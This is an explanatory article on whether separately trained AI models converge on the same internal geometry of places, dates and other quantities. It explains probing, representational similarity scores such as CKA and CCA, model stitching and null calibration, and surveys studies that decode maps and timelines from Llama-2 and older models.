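# Do different AI models converge on the same internal geometry of space, time, number and colour?

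## What does it mean for two models to share a geometry of the world?

The representational geometry of a neural network is the pattern of distances and directions among the vectors it computes for a set of inputs. In large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text, that pattern sometimes resembles something outside the text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, recovered a recognisable world map from the vectors that one such model computes for place names, and a rough timeline from its vectors for historical figures. Other researchers have made similar claims about numbers and colours. Since 2024, researchers have also argued about whether separately trained models end up with the same geometry, which is hard to follow without knowing what "the same" means.

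### From a word or an image to a vector

A neural network does arithmetic, so its input must be numbers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored list of numbers for each one. This list is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The vectors in Llama-2, the Meta model family that Gurnee and Tegmark studied, have 4,096 dimensions in the smallest version and 8,192 in the largest. An image is already a grid of numbers (pixel brightnesses), and a vision network turns that grid, or small patches of it, into vectors too.

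The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes in a set of vectors and hands on a changed set. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer adds two corrections to the vector at each position in the text. The attention part brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part then transforms each position on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the step as

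$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for the vectors once attention has added its share. The vector for "bank" therefore starts out the same in every sentence, and some layers later it differs according to whether the preceding words were about money or rivers.

The vector at a given layer is the model's *representation* of the input, also called an activation or, at the input layer, an embedding. This is how engineers use the word. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that philosophers usually say a state represents a feature of the world only if it tracks that feature and also plays the right kind of role in the system.

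To get one vector per city, a researcher feeds the city's name to the model, picks a layer and keeps the vector at the name's last token. A few thousand names give a cloud of points. The researcher can then check whether the point for Lyon is nearer to Paris than to Lagos, or whether a direction through the cloud runs from south to north. An arrangement that mirrors a structure outside the model, such as the positions of cities or the order of years, is a *world geometry*.

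Static word vectors are an older, simpler technology. Methods such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText learn one fixed vector for each word from the words that occur near it, so "bank" has the same vector in every context. These vectors are a useful baseline because any information they already contain about a city can be explained without a model's stack of layers.

### Reading a property out

Nobody can look at 8,192 dimensions, so researchers mostly use a *linear probe*, a linear model that they fit to predict some property from the representations. Gurnee and Tegmark took 39,585 places from around the world, stacked the vectors into a matrix $A$ with one row per place, put the latitudes and longitudes into a matrix $Y$, and solved

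$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes this *ridge* regression. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights per coordinate could fit a lot of noise. The fitted probe predicts a new place's latitude as one weighted sum of the entries in that place's vector, and its longitude as another.

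The score that counts comes from places that played no part in the fitting. It is usually R², the share of the property's variance that the probe predicts:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than guessing the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In the largest Llama-2 model, the probe scored 0.911 for places worldwide but only 0.359 for places within New York City, most of which are obscure. A more flexible, nonlinear probe scored 0.926 and 0.312 on the same two sets, so restricting the probe to weighted sums loses little accuracy here.

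A probe's good score can come partly from the probe itself rather than from the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted a surprising amount of information from networks with random weights. It also describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who trained the probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracted its score on those from its score on the real ones.

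Gurnee and Tegmark raise a more specific worry about maps. A model might have only a yes-or-no direction for each country. A probe could then assign each direction the coordinates of the middle of that country and produce a decent world map, but all the geometry would have come from the probe's training labels. To test for this, they left whole countries out of the fitting. They measured the error for each place as the fraction of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so chance is 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when countries were left out. Those countries tended to land in the right direction relative to the rest of the map but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark seem right to call this weak evidence that the arrangement is the model's own, and to concede that a hierarchy of regional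 yes-or-no features might produce the same result.

Even a perfect probe leaves open whether the model does anything with the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on data in which a property such as tense never varied, so that it could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about as well as from models that needed it. Elazar and colleagues, whose work Belinkov reviews, came at the problem from the other side. They fitted a probe with weight vector $w$, deleted the component of each representation along it,

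$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and repeated this until little of the property remained. Properties that probes could read very well turned out not always to matter much for the language model's predictions. (A null result of this kind is itself ambiguous, as Barez and colleagues note, since the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.)

### Three claims that people run together

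When someone reports that two models "have the same map", the report could mean any of the following.

- *Shared information*: a probe can decode the same property from both models.
- *Shared shape*: the items form the same arrangement in both models, up to rotation and scaling.
- *Shared use*: both models compute their answers from that arrangement.

The allowance for rotation is there because the axes of a transformer's main vectors have no special meaning. Two training runs could store one and the same arrangement at different angles. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) lists translation, scaling and orthogonal transformations (rotations and mirror images) among the differences that methods for comparing models set aside. In symbols, two models with representations $f$ and $g$ share a shape if

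$$g(x_i) \approx s\,Q f(x_i) + t$$

for every item $x_i$, with a single number $s$, a single orthogonal matrix $Q$ and a single offset $t$. Every distance in one model is then $s$ times the corresponding distance in the other.

Two models can encode the same information in different shapes. As an example, four invented cities sit at the corners of a rectangle, and P and S are capitals.

| City | Map position (east, north) | Vector in model 1 | Vector in model 2 |
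|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 20) |
| Q | (3, 0) | (0, 6) | (3, 0, 0) |
| R | (0, 4) | (−8, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| S | (3, 4) | (−8, 6) | (3, 4, 20) |

Model 1 holds the map after a quarter turn and a doubling in size. A probe gets "east" by halving the second entry and "north" by halving the first and flipping its sign. Model 2 holds the map in its first two entries and spends a third, much larger one on whether the city is a capital. A probe reads the first two and gives the third a weight of zero. Both probes are exact, with an R² of 1. (Four points in three dimensions would let a probe fit any target at all, so imagine that thousands of further cities follow the same pattern.)

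In model 1, P is 6 from Q, 8 from R and 10 from S, exactly double the map's distances of 3, 4 and 5. In model 2, P is about 20.2 from Q, 20.4 from R and 5 from S, so the city farthest from P on the map is now the nearest. No rotation or rescaling will turn one model's arrangement into the other's.

More generally, if we multiply all of a model's vectors by any invertible matrix, a linear probe can still make the same predictions with adjusted weights, even though the distances between the vectors may change greatly. Real models do have something like the third entry of model 2. When Gurnee and Tegmark looked at the directions along which Llama-2's vectors varied most, the first several separated kinds of entity, and the probe needed further directions to predict position. Two copies of model 2 would agree with each other perfectly, but neither would have the distances of the map, so agreement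 between models has to be measured separately from agreement with the world.

To show that two models use a representation in the same way, an experimenter has to change it in each model and observe the output. Gurnee and Tegmark did this on a small scale in one model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. They gave it prompts stating that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19" and held a single date-sensitive neuron at a series of fixed values. Changing that neuron alone could change which decade the model predicted. This is good evidence that one model uses one signal about time, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the whole timeline, and a claim of shared use would need the same experiment on a second model. Two models can also share use in a looser sense without sharing a shape. Barez and colleagues distinguish "weak universality", where models arrive at the same algorithms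 through different representations, from "strong universality", where the representations also agree.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Research on this question predates today's language models. For *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The classifiers' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers then paired neurons across networks by how closely their responses to the same images correlated. The best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3, so some features appeared in every run and others did not. Two networks often had groups of neurons that covered the same small subspace but divided it along different axes, which is a reason to compare arrangements of points instead of single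 neurons.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks with different objectives, data and even modalities (images, text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's cave. Images and sentences are shadows of one underlying world, and models that learn from enough shadows should recover that same world. Huh and colleagues define a representation's structure as its kernel, the table of inner products $K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$ between all pairs of items, and two models align to the extent that their kernels are similar. Rotation leaves inner products unchanged, so the hypothesis is about shared shape. The main evidence for it consists of similarity scores, including scores comparing vision models with language models on captioned pictures.

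Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models converge. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so each added task shrinks the set of solutions, and predicting text from the whole internet involves many tasks. Second, if a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to get close to it, whatever its architecture. Third, deep networks tend towards simple fits, even though a very large network could fit its data in countless elaborate ways. Huh and colleagues argue that this tendency strengthens with size.

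The pressure from tasks looks weaker for shape than for information. A layer can stretch its vectors by any invertible matrix and the next layer can undo the stretch, leaving every output as it was, so success at tasks does not by itself pin down distances. Something else has to, either the simplicity bias or a training objective that scores inner products directly. Huh and colleagues work out the second case for an idealised world of discrete events, in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event. Take a contrastive learner, which trains by telling pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. At its optimum, the inner product of two vectors equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information,

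$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

which measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. One-to-one observation leaves these probabilities untouched, so a learner that sees only images and a learner that reads only text end up with the same kernel.

Real captions leave things out, and the paper says that its proof does not cover such cases. It tentatively suggests that models will agree only up to a limit set by the information the two signals share and the capacity of each model. It also acknowledges that the tastes, goals and hardware AI researchers share are another reason for convergence.

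Researchers dispute how well the hypothesis has held up. Barez and colleagues judge that strong universality has less support than weak universality, and Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, re-tested the similarity scores behind the hypothesis. Shared geometry is also hard to interpret. Two models might have the same geometry because the world has a certain structure or because both learned from much the same web pages, and Landau and Keren argue that alignment alone cannot establish what either model represents. The two questions are therefore whether the geometries of space, time, number and colour recur in models that differ in architecture, size and training data, and, if they do, what the recurrence shows.

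## How is the similarity of two models' representations measured?

A similarity score is a single number computed from the vectors that two models produce for the same $n$ items, such as the names of $n$ cities. The first model's vectors form a matrix $X$ with one row per city and $d_x$ columns, and the second model's form a matrix $Y$ with one row per city and $d_y$ columns. Subtracting each column's mean from its entries centres both sets of points at zero before the score is computed.

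Two models' vectors for the same city can't meaningfully be compared entry by entry. The vectors may have different numbers of entries, and even if they have the same number, there is no reason for entry 17 in one to correspond to entry 17 in the other. We can reorder the neurons in a layer, reorder the weights that follow to match, and get a network that behaves identically. Any invertible map of the vectors can also leave the network's behaviour unchanged, since the next layer can undo it.

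Any usable score therefore has to disregard some differences between $X$ and $Y$, and scores differ mainly in which ones they disregard. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue for disregarding rotations, reflections and a uniform change of scale, but not every invertible map. They argue this partly because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, generally runs the same way if we rotate the activations but not if we stretch them. They also found that the activations of networks trained from different random starts vary most along similar directions. A score that disregards every invertible map loses this information, because it can't distinguish two networks that agree only in the directions along which their activations vary most from two that agree only in the directions along which they vary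 least.

### Scores that fit one model to the other

The simplest score is the fit of a learned linear map. Predict every column of $X$ as a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ and take the share of variance explained:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{LR}} = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert X - YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is a linear probe whose target is the second model's entire representation. Any invertible linear map of $Y$ leaves the score unchanged, because the weights $B$ can undo it. For $X$, only rotation and uniform scaling leave the score unchanged. The score is also asymmetric, since $Y$ may predict $X$ well while $X$ predicts $Y$ badly.

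Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two sides alike. It finds the weighted sum of $X$'s columns and the weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate most strongly with each other, and records that correlation as $\rho_1$. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and continues up to the smaller of the two widths, $p$. A common summary is

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \rho_i^2$$

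Any invertible linear map of either model leaves this unchanged, so CCA is a test of shared information and says little about shape.

Both scores are unreliable when there are too few items relative to dimensions. With 1,000 cities and 4,096 dimensions, a regression can reproduce any target exactly, including random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that once there are at least as many dimensions as items, a score that is unchanged by any invertible linear map gives the same result for every full-rank representation. Researchers therefore need many more items than dimensions, or need to score the map on items not used to fit it. Two variants of CCA reduce the problem without removing it. SVCCA first discards the directions along which a model's vectors vary least, and PWCCA gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the original representation.

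*Procrustes distance* allows only a rotation or reflection $Q$ and measures what is left over:

$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert X - YQ\rVert_F$$

The best $Q$ is exactly $VU^\top$, where $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition. The two models need equal widths, which can be achieved by padding the narrower one with zeros. The distance also depends on scale unless the researcher first rescales both clouds to the same size. Procrustes distance closely matches the definition of shared shape, and it is sensitive to the global layout because large displacements dominate the sum.

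### Scores that compare two tables

The alternative is to make a table for each model of how similar it represents every item as being to every other, and then compare the tables. This avoids having to match the models' axes.

Linear CKA uses the tables of inner products, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. If we read each table as one long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it. An equivalent formula needs only the columns:

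$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and neither rotation nor uniform scaling affects it. To see why the main directions dominate, let $u_i$ be the pattern of the items along the $i$-th main direction of $X$ and $\lambda_i$ the variation along it, with $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ for $Y$. The numerator is then $\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2$. CCA has the same sum without the weights $\lambda_i\mu_j$. A direction with ten times the spread of another has a hundred times the $\lambda$, so linear CKA is mostly a report on the coarse global layout. (Other kernels are possible. One that falls off quickly with distance shifts the emphasis to close pairs.)

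RSA comes from neuroscience. It lists the distances between all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of items in each model and correlates the two lists, usually by rank:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}(D_X),\ \mathrm{rank}(D_Y)\big)$$

With Euclidean distances, the RSA score doesn't change when a representation is rotated, uniformly scaled, or distorted in a way that keeps the distances in the same order. The score includes every pair of items, and most pairs are not close neighbours, so RSA too mainly measures global structure.

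Mutual kNN is local. For each item $i$, let $N_X(i)$ be the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the first model and $N_Y(i)$ the set in the second. Then

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

The score depends only on which items are neighbours, not on how near they are. Any change that leaves the neighbour sets the same has no effect on it, even if distant items move a lot.

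Here is an example with five cities and $k=2$. Model A's lists are those of the real map, and model B's are invented.

| City | Neighbours in model A | Neighbours in model B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | Madrid, Paris | Madrid, Berlin | 1 |
| Madrid | Lisbon, Paris | Lisbon, Berlin | 1 |
| Paris | Berlin, Madrid | Berlin, Warsaw | 1 |
| Berlin | Warsaw, Paris | Paris, Madrid | 1 |
| Warsaw | Berlin, Paris | Paris, Berlin | 2 |

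The models share 6 of 10 neighbours, a score of 0.6, which is only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. If model B picked two neighbours at random from the other four cities, each of A's neighbours would have a probability of 2/4 of being among them. In general, the expected score by chance is $k/(n-1)$ for $n$ items with $k$ neighbours each. With 1,024 items and $k=10$, chance is about 0.01, so a score of 0.6 would be very strong agreement.

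Whether two models count as similar can depend on which score is used. The four invented cities in the previous section sat at the corners of a rectangle. Model 1 represented this map rotated and doubled in size, while model 2 represented the map plus a much larger third entry that marked capitals. The last column gives the score between these two models.

| Score | What leaves it unchanged | What it responds to | Model 1 against model 2 |
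|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map, R² | any invertible map of the predicting model; rotation and scaling of the other | shared information | 1 from model 2 to model 1; 0.06 in reverse |
| CCA, mean squared | any invertible map of either model | shared information | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, sizes equalised | rotation, reflection, scaling | global layout | 1.23 (0 is identical, 1.41 is no overlap) |
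| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, scaling | global layout, mostly the main directions | 0.05 |
| RSA, Euclidean | the same, plus anything that keeps distances in order | global layout | −0.5 |
| Mutual kNN, $k=1$ | anything that keeps the neighbour sets | local neighbourhoods | 0 |

CCA would show a perfect match and CKA would show almost none, and both results would be correct because the two methods measure different things.

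The main evidence for preferring CKA to CCA is a test by Kornblith and colleagues, who trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4% and mean squared CCA 10.6%. In transformers, however, all the measures did reasonably well and CCA was among the best, so CKA's advantage may not carry over to language models. Two networks can also have high CKA and still differ a lot. In the classifiers' last layer before the output, two networks shared only about ten dimensions, one for each class of image.

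### Joining two networks

None of these scores involves running a network. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites two benchmark studies in which such scores often missed changes that strongly affected a network's predictions, or reacted to changes that didn't affect them. Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, instead runs one network on the other's vectors to test whether it can work with them.

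The researcher takes network A's layers up to some depth and network B's layers from that depth onwards, and joins them with a small trainable layer, usually a linear map. Training adjusts only this "stitch". If the combined network is at least as accurate as B alone, the two networks count as compatible at that depth.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that two models can be stitched together successfully even when they represent different things. They used images of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own background colour, so a network could classify them by colour or by shape. They trained one network to use colour and another to use shape, then stitched the front of the colour network to the back of the shape network. The stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

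The colour network could have passed along some shape information that it never used itself, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They fed plain patches of colour to a colour network and stitched it into networks trained on greyscale digits. Accuracy was 100% at every depth, compared with 99.0% for the digit networks on their own task. They then replaced the first network with random vectors generated in clusters, one cluster per class. Stitching these vectors into a network trained on ImageNet photographs gave an accuracy of 96.59% at the third of six possible joins and 100% at the later ones. The network's accuracy on the photographs themselves was 76.13%.

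Smith and colleagues think clustering explains most of this, and linear algebra supports that explanation. A linear map can send ten cluster centres to any ten chosen points, as long as the centres are linearly independent. Training the stitch therefore means finding where each class lies in network B's representation and sending one cluster there, whether the cluster stands for a shape, a colour or nothing at all. Accuracy fell when the researchers added noise around the centres that made the clusters overlap. Not everything can be stitched, since the noise scored below 5% accuracy at the two earliest joins in the ImageNet network.

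The experiments with patches and noise depart from normal practice, because the stitch learned a different task from the one network B had learned. But the original colour-and-shape experiment did follow normal practice, and it is enough to show that compatibility does not imply shared content. The inference in the other direction has stronger support. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that the similarity of two models' kernels bounds the error after stitching. It also suggests stitching from a network with random weights, to see how much of the performance comes from the stitch alone.

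Some of the trouble may come from how researchers train the stitch. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that training it to produce the right final answers can be too lenient, because the stitch can exploit quirks in how network B reaches its decisions. It adds that training the stitch to reproduce B's vectors at the join can be too strict, since this penalises errors in directions that B's later layers never use. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the joined network to imitate B's activations from the join up to the second-to-last layer. A successful stitch of the usual kind shows at most that A separates the items B needs to keep apart, so two models could pass the test while arranging the cities quite differently.

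### Why bigger models look more alike

Mutual kNN and some other similarity scores have chance levels above zero. Gröger and colleagues identify two ways similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common.

One is width. Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ contain independent random features, each with variance 1. The sample covariance between a column of $X$ and a column of $Y$ then averages zero, but in any finite sample it is a little above or below. Its expected square is $1/(n-1)$. CKA squares all $d_x d_y$ of these covariances and adds them up, so the errors accumulate instead of cancelling:

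$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \tfrac{1}{n-1}X^\top Y\Big\rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

To turn this into a CKA score, take Gaussian features and equal widths $d$. The numerator of CKA has the expected value $(n-1)d^2$. Each of the two factors in the denominator has an expected square of $(n-1)d(n+d)$, so their product is about the same. Dividing gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{(n-1)\,d^2}{(n-1)\,d\,(n+d)} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

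When there are as many dimensions as items, two sets of pure noise have a CKA of about 0.5. With 4,096 dimensions and 512 items, it is about 0.89. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which lowers this baseline, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to typical values. But the baseline still depends on the model, and this alone can make raw CKA rise with model size.

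Procrustes similarity drifts upwards much as CKA does. The chance level of mutual kNN, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on width, and the researcher can hold it constant across models. RSA stayed near zero in simulations by Gröger and colleagues, because it is a correlation and is as likely to be negative as positive by chance.

The second problem is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model should match which layer of another, so researchers often compute the score for every pair of layers and report the best. For models with $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers there are $M = L_A L_B$ pairs. If chance scores average $\mu$ and their upward fluctuations have a typical size $\sigma$, the expected maximum satisfies

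$$\mathbb{E}[\max] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant $C$. This is only an upper limit, and neighbouring layers resemble each other, which makes the effective number of comparisons smaller than $M$. It is also slow growth. Going from two 12-layer models to two 48-layer models raises $M$ from 144 to 2,304, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only a quarter. Still, when Gröger and colleagues filled the layers of two imaginary models with independent noise, the best raw CKA was clearly higher for 128 layers than for 2. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so the two effects add up.

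### Setting the zero point

Their remedy, null calibration, is to measure the chance level directly for each pair of models. It goes as follows.

1. Compute the score $s$ for the two models with the items correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that the first model's vector for Lyon is now opposite the second model's vector for, say, Lagos. Recompute the score. Each model's own geometry is intact, and only the correspondence between them has gone.
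3. Repeat this at least 200 times with fresh shuffles.
4. Pool the shuffled scores with the real one, sort them, and take the 95th percentile as the new zero, $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
5. Rescale, so that $\tau$ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

Suppose two models each have as many dimensions as there are items, and are modestly related, so that their CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited data. The algebra behind $d/(n+d)$ gives an expected raw score of about 0.625, while shuffled pairs score about 0.5. Rescaling gives 0.125/0.5, or 0.25, the correct value. (The calibrated value would be slightly lower, because the 95th percentile is slightly above the average shuffled score.) The method also seems to behave sensibly on real networks. In two families of vision models whose members differed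 only in width, the zero point at 1,024 images rose with the combined width of the pair, with a correlation of 0.88.

When the reported figure is the best score among many layer pairs, each shuffle has to repeat the search for the best pair. The researcher applies the same reordering of the inputs to every layer of the second model, recomputes the scores for all layer pairs, and records the highest. These maxima form the chance distribution. Using one reordering for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, which affects how high the maximum can go by chance. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the best is not enough, because the maximum still rises with the number of layers. In the image–text comparisons behind the platonic representation hypothesis, calibration removes most of the upward trend with model capability from the global scores but leaves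 it in the neighbourhood scores.

The calibration assumes that, if the models were unrelated, any pairing of items would be as likely as any other. Clustered items violate this assumption. Suppose the cities come from fifty countries and two models both group them by country, but their arrangements within each country are unrelated. Shuffling the whole list destroys the shared grouping, so the real pairing scores much higher than the shuffled ones, and the result may be mistaken for a shared map. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping. If we reorder cities only within their own country, the shared grouping contributes to the shuffled scores too, and only similarity in the arrangement within countries can raise the real score above the new baseline.

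Shuffling also cannot separate one cause of agreement from another. Two models might both place city names partly by spelling, grouping Spanish-looking names together and Polish-looking names together. That agreement is real and will survive calibration even if neither model has anything like a map. To remove it, researchers have to guess the shared cause. Cui and colleagues (2022), cited by Gröger and colleagues, use regression to subtract the similarity already present in the inputs before computing CKA or RSA.

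## Do different language models hold the same map and timeline?

Researchers have decoded geographic coordinates from about a dozen families of language models, but dates from far fewer models. Hardly anyone has checked whether different models' maps have the same shape. Much of the later work builds on Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 experiments on Llama-2.

### Six sets of names

Gurnee and Tegmark collected three sets of places, covering the world, the United States and New York City. They also collected three sets of dated items: historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000; songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. Each place in the world set, and each song, film or book, had to have a Wikipedia article with at least 5,000 views over three years, to exclude names that a model was unlikely to have learned. The source was English Wikipedia,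 so the English-speaking world is over-represented among the places.

They fitted a separate ridge probe to the vectors from each layer. These are the R² values on unseen names, 60% of the way through the layers:

| Names | Number | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
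| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Size made the least difference for world places, where the 7B model was already near the ceiling, and the most for headlines. A small neural network in place of the linear probe never raised R² by more than 0.02 in any of the eighteen combinations of model and dataset, and often lowered it. (A good linear readout doesn't mean that the years lie along a straight line inside the model, since a weighted sum can also read position off a curve.)

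In the 70B model, prompts that asked for the latitude and longitude, or mentioned that a place was in New York, made almost no difference to the scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat. For headlines, probing the full stop at the end worked better than probing the last word.

Leaving whole blocks of data out of the probe's training hurt the timelines much less than the maps. In the 70B model, the error for historical figures rose from 0.115 to 0.119 when the training data included nobody from their century. For New York places, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433 when the data included nothing from their borough, and chance is 0.5. The small rise for historical figures is evidence against a separate yes-or-no direction for each century, though a probe could still infer the missing century from those on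 either side if adjacent centuries share features, such as fashions in names.

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested the probes on kinds of entity left out of training. When they left out one kind of place at a time, the error on the world dataset rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. For artworks, the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271, although the probes still put the works in roughly the right order. That pattern would fit a constant offset, for example if the probe dated all books too early by the same amount.

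Finally, they looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. One such neuron in the 7B model correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of artworks, though nobody had trained it to do so. When they fixed one "space neuron" at zero, many of the predictions that worsened most were of the word "Europe". Neurons like these make it less likely that the signal is an artifact of the probes, but they all come from one model.

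### Older maps from text

Researchers made maps from text long before large language models existed. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) took 50 large US cities and article samples of 3 to 5 million words from each of three newspapers. They counted which words appeared in which paragraphs, compressed the table of counts to 300 dimensions per word, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of cities. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the cities on a plane, with similar ones close together.

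The east–west axis from the *Wall Street Journal* correlated with true longitude at 0.61. The other five correlations, for latitude and longitude across the three papers, were between 0.29 and 0.44. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on an almost blank sheet, their average positions correlated with the true ones at 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude. The newspaper maps were crude, but they were made without coordinates, so they test the arrangement itself in a way that a probe does not. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports that Louwerse and Benesh later predicted the coordinates of places in Middle-earth from word counts in *The Lord of the Rings*.

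The three newspaper maps also differed systematically from each other. The map from the *Los Angeles Times* had larger errors in the West and smaller ones in the Midwest than the maps from the two New York papers. All three were made with the same method from papers published in nearly the same years, so the choice of text is the likely cause. This is an early sign that different training data can distort a map differently, but the evidence is weak because the maps were noisy and covered only 50 cities.

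Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, extended the question to transformers. They put the names of 3,527 cities into short sentences such as "He lives in X", averaged the vectors of the last four layers, and fitted probes for latitude and longitude. Each probe's score was the fractional reduction in its error, in kilometres, compared with a probe fitted to shuffled coordinates, so 0.5 means half the error.

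| Model (2021 study) | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Cosine, same country | Cosine, different countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.498 | 0.666 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| BERT base | 0.454 | 0.479 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| BERT large | 0.555 | 0.585 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | 0.364 | 0.424 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.398 | 0.466 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.466 | 0.517 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Only the large BERT model beat word2vec, and only with the linear probe. Average errors ranged from 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, accurate enough to identify the continent. Liétard and colleagues concluded that these models encoded limited geographic information, and not much more than word2vec did. The comparison slightly favoured word2vec, because it was trained on 150 billion words of news and BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia.

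The models look quite different in the last two columns, which describe shape. In word2vec, two cities in the same country are much more similar than two in different countries, but in GPT-2 they are only barely more similar. Much of this difference is probably an artefact. If all of a model's vectors share a large common component, every cosine is close to 1 however the cities are arranged. Subtracting the mean vector first would remove that component. Differences in raw cosines are therefore weak evidence that the models' maps differ.

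### Size, family and training data

Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the 2021 results were weak because the largest model had only 345 million parameters. Godey and colleagues tested the effect of size. They used almost the same list of world places, put each into the question "Where is X in the world?", and fitted ridge probes to the last token of the name. Their models included six families that predict the next token (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, GPT-Neo, mGPT and Llama-2) and several BERT-type models, which read text in both directions and fill in blanks.

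R² rose with model size across model families, and even very small models gave a recognisable but blurry map. Architecture seemed to matter less than size, with some exceptions. For example, BERT large, with 336 million parameters, matched a Pythia model three times its size. The prompt may partly explain this, because BERT's vector for a name can include information from the words "in the world" that follow it, while Pythia's cannot.

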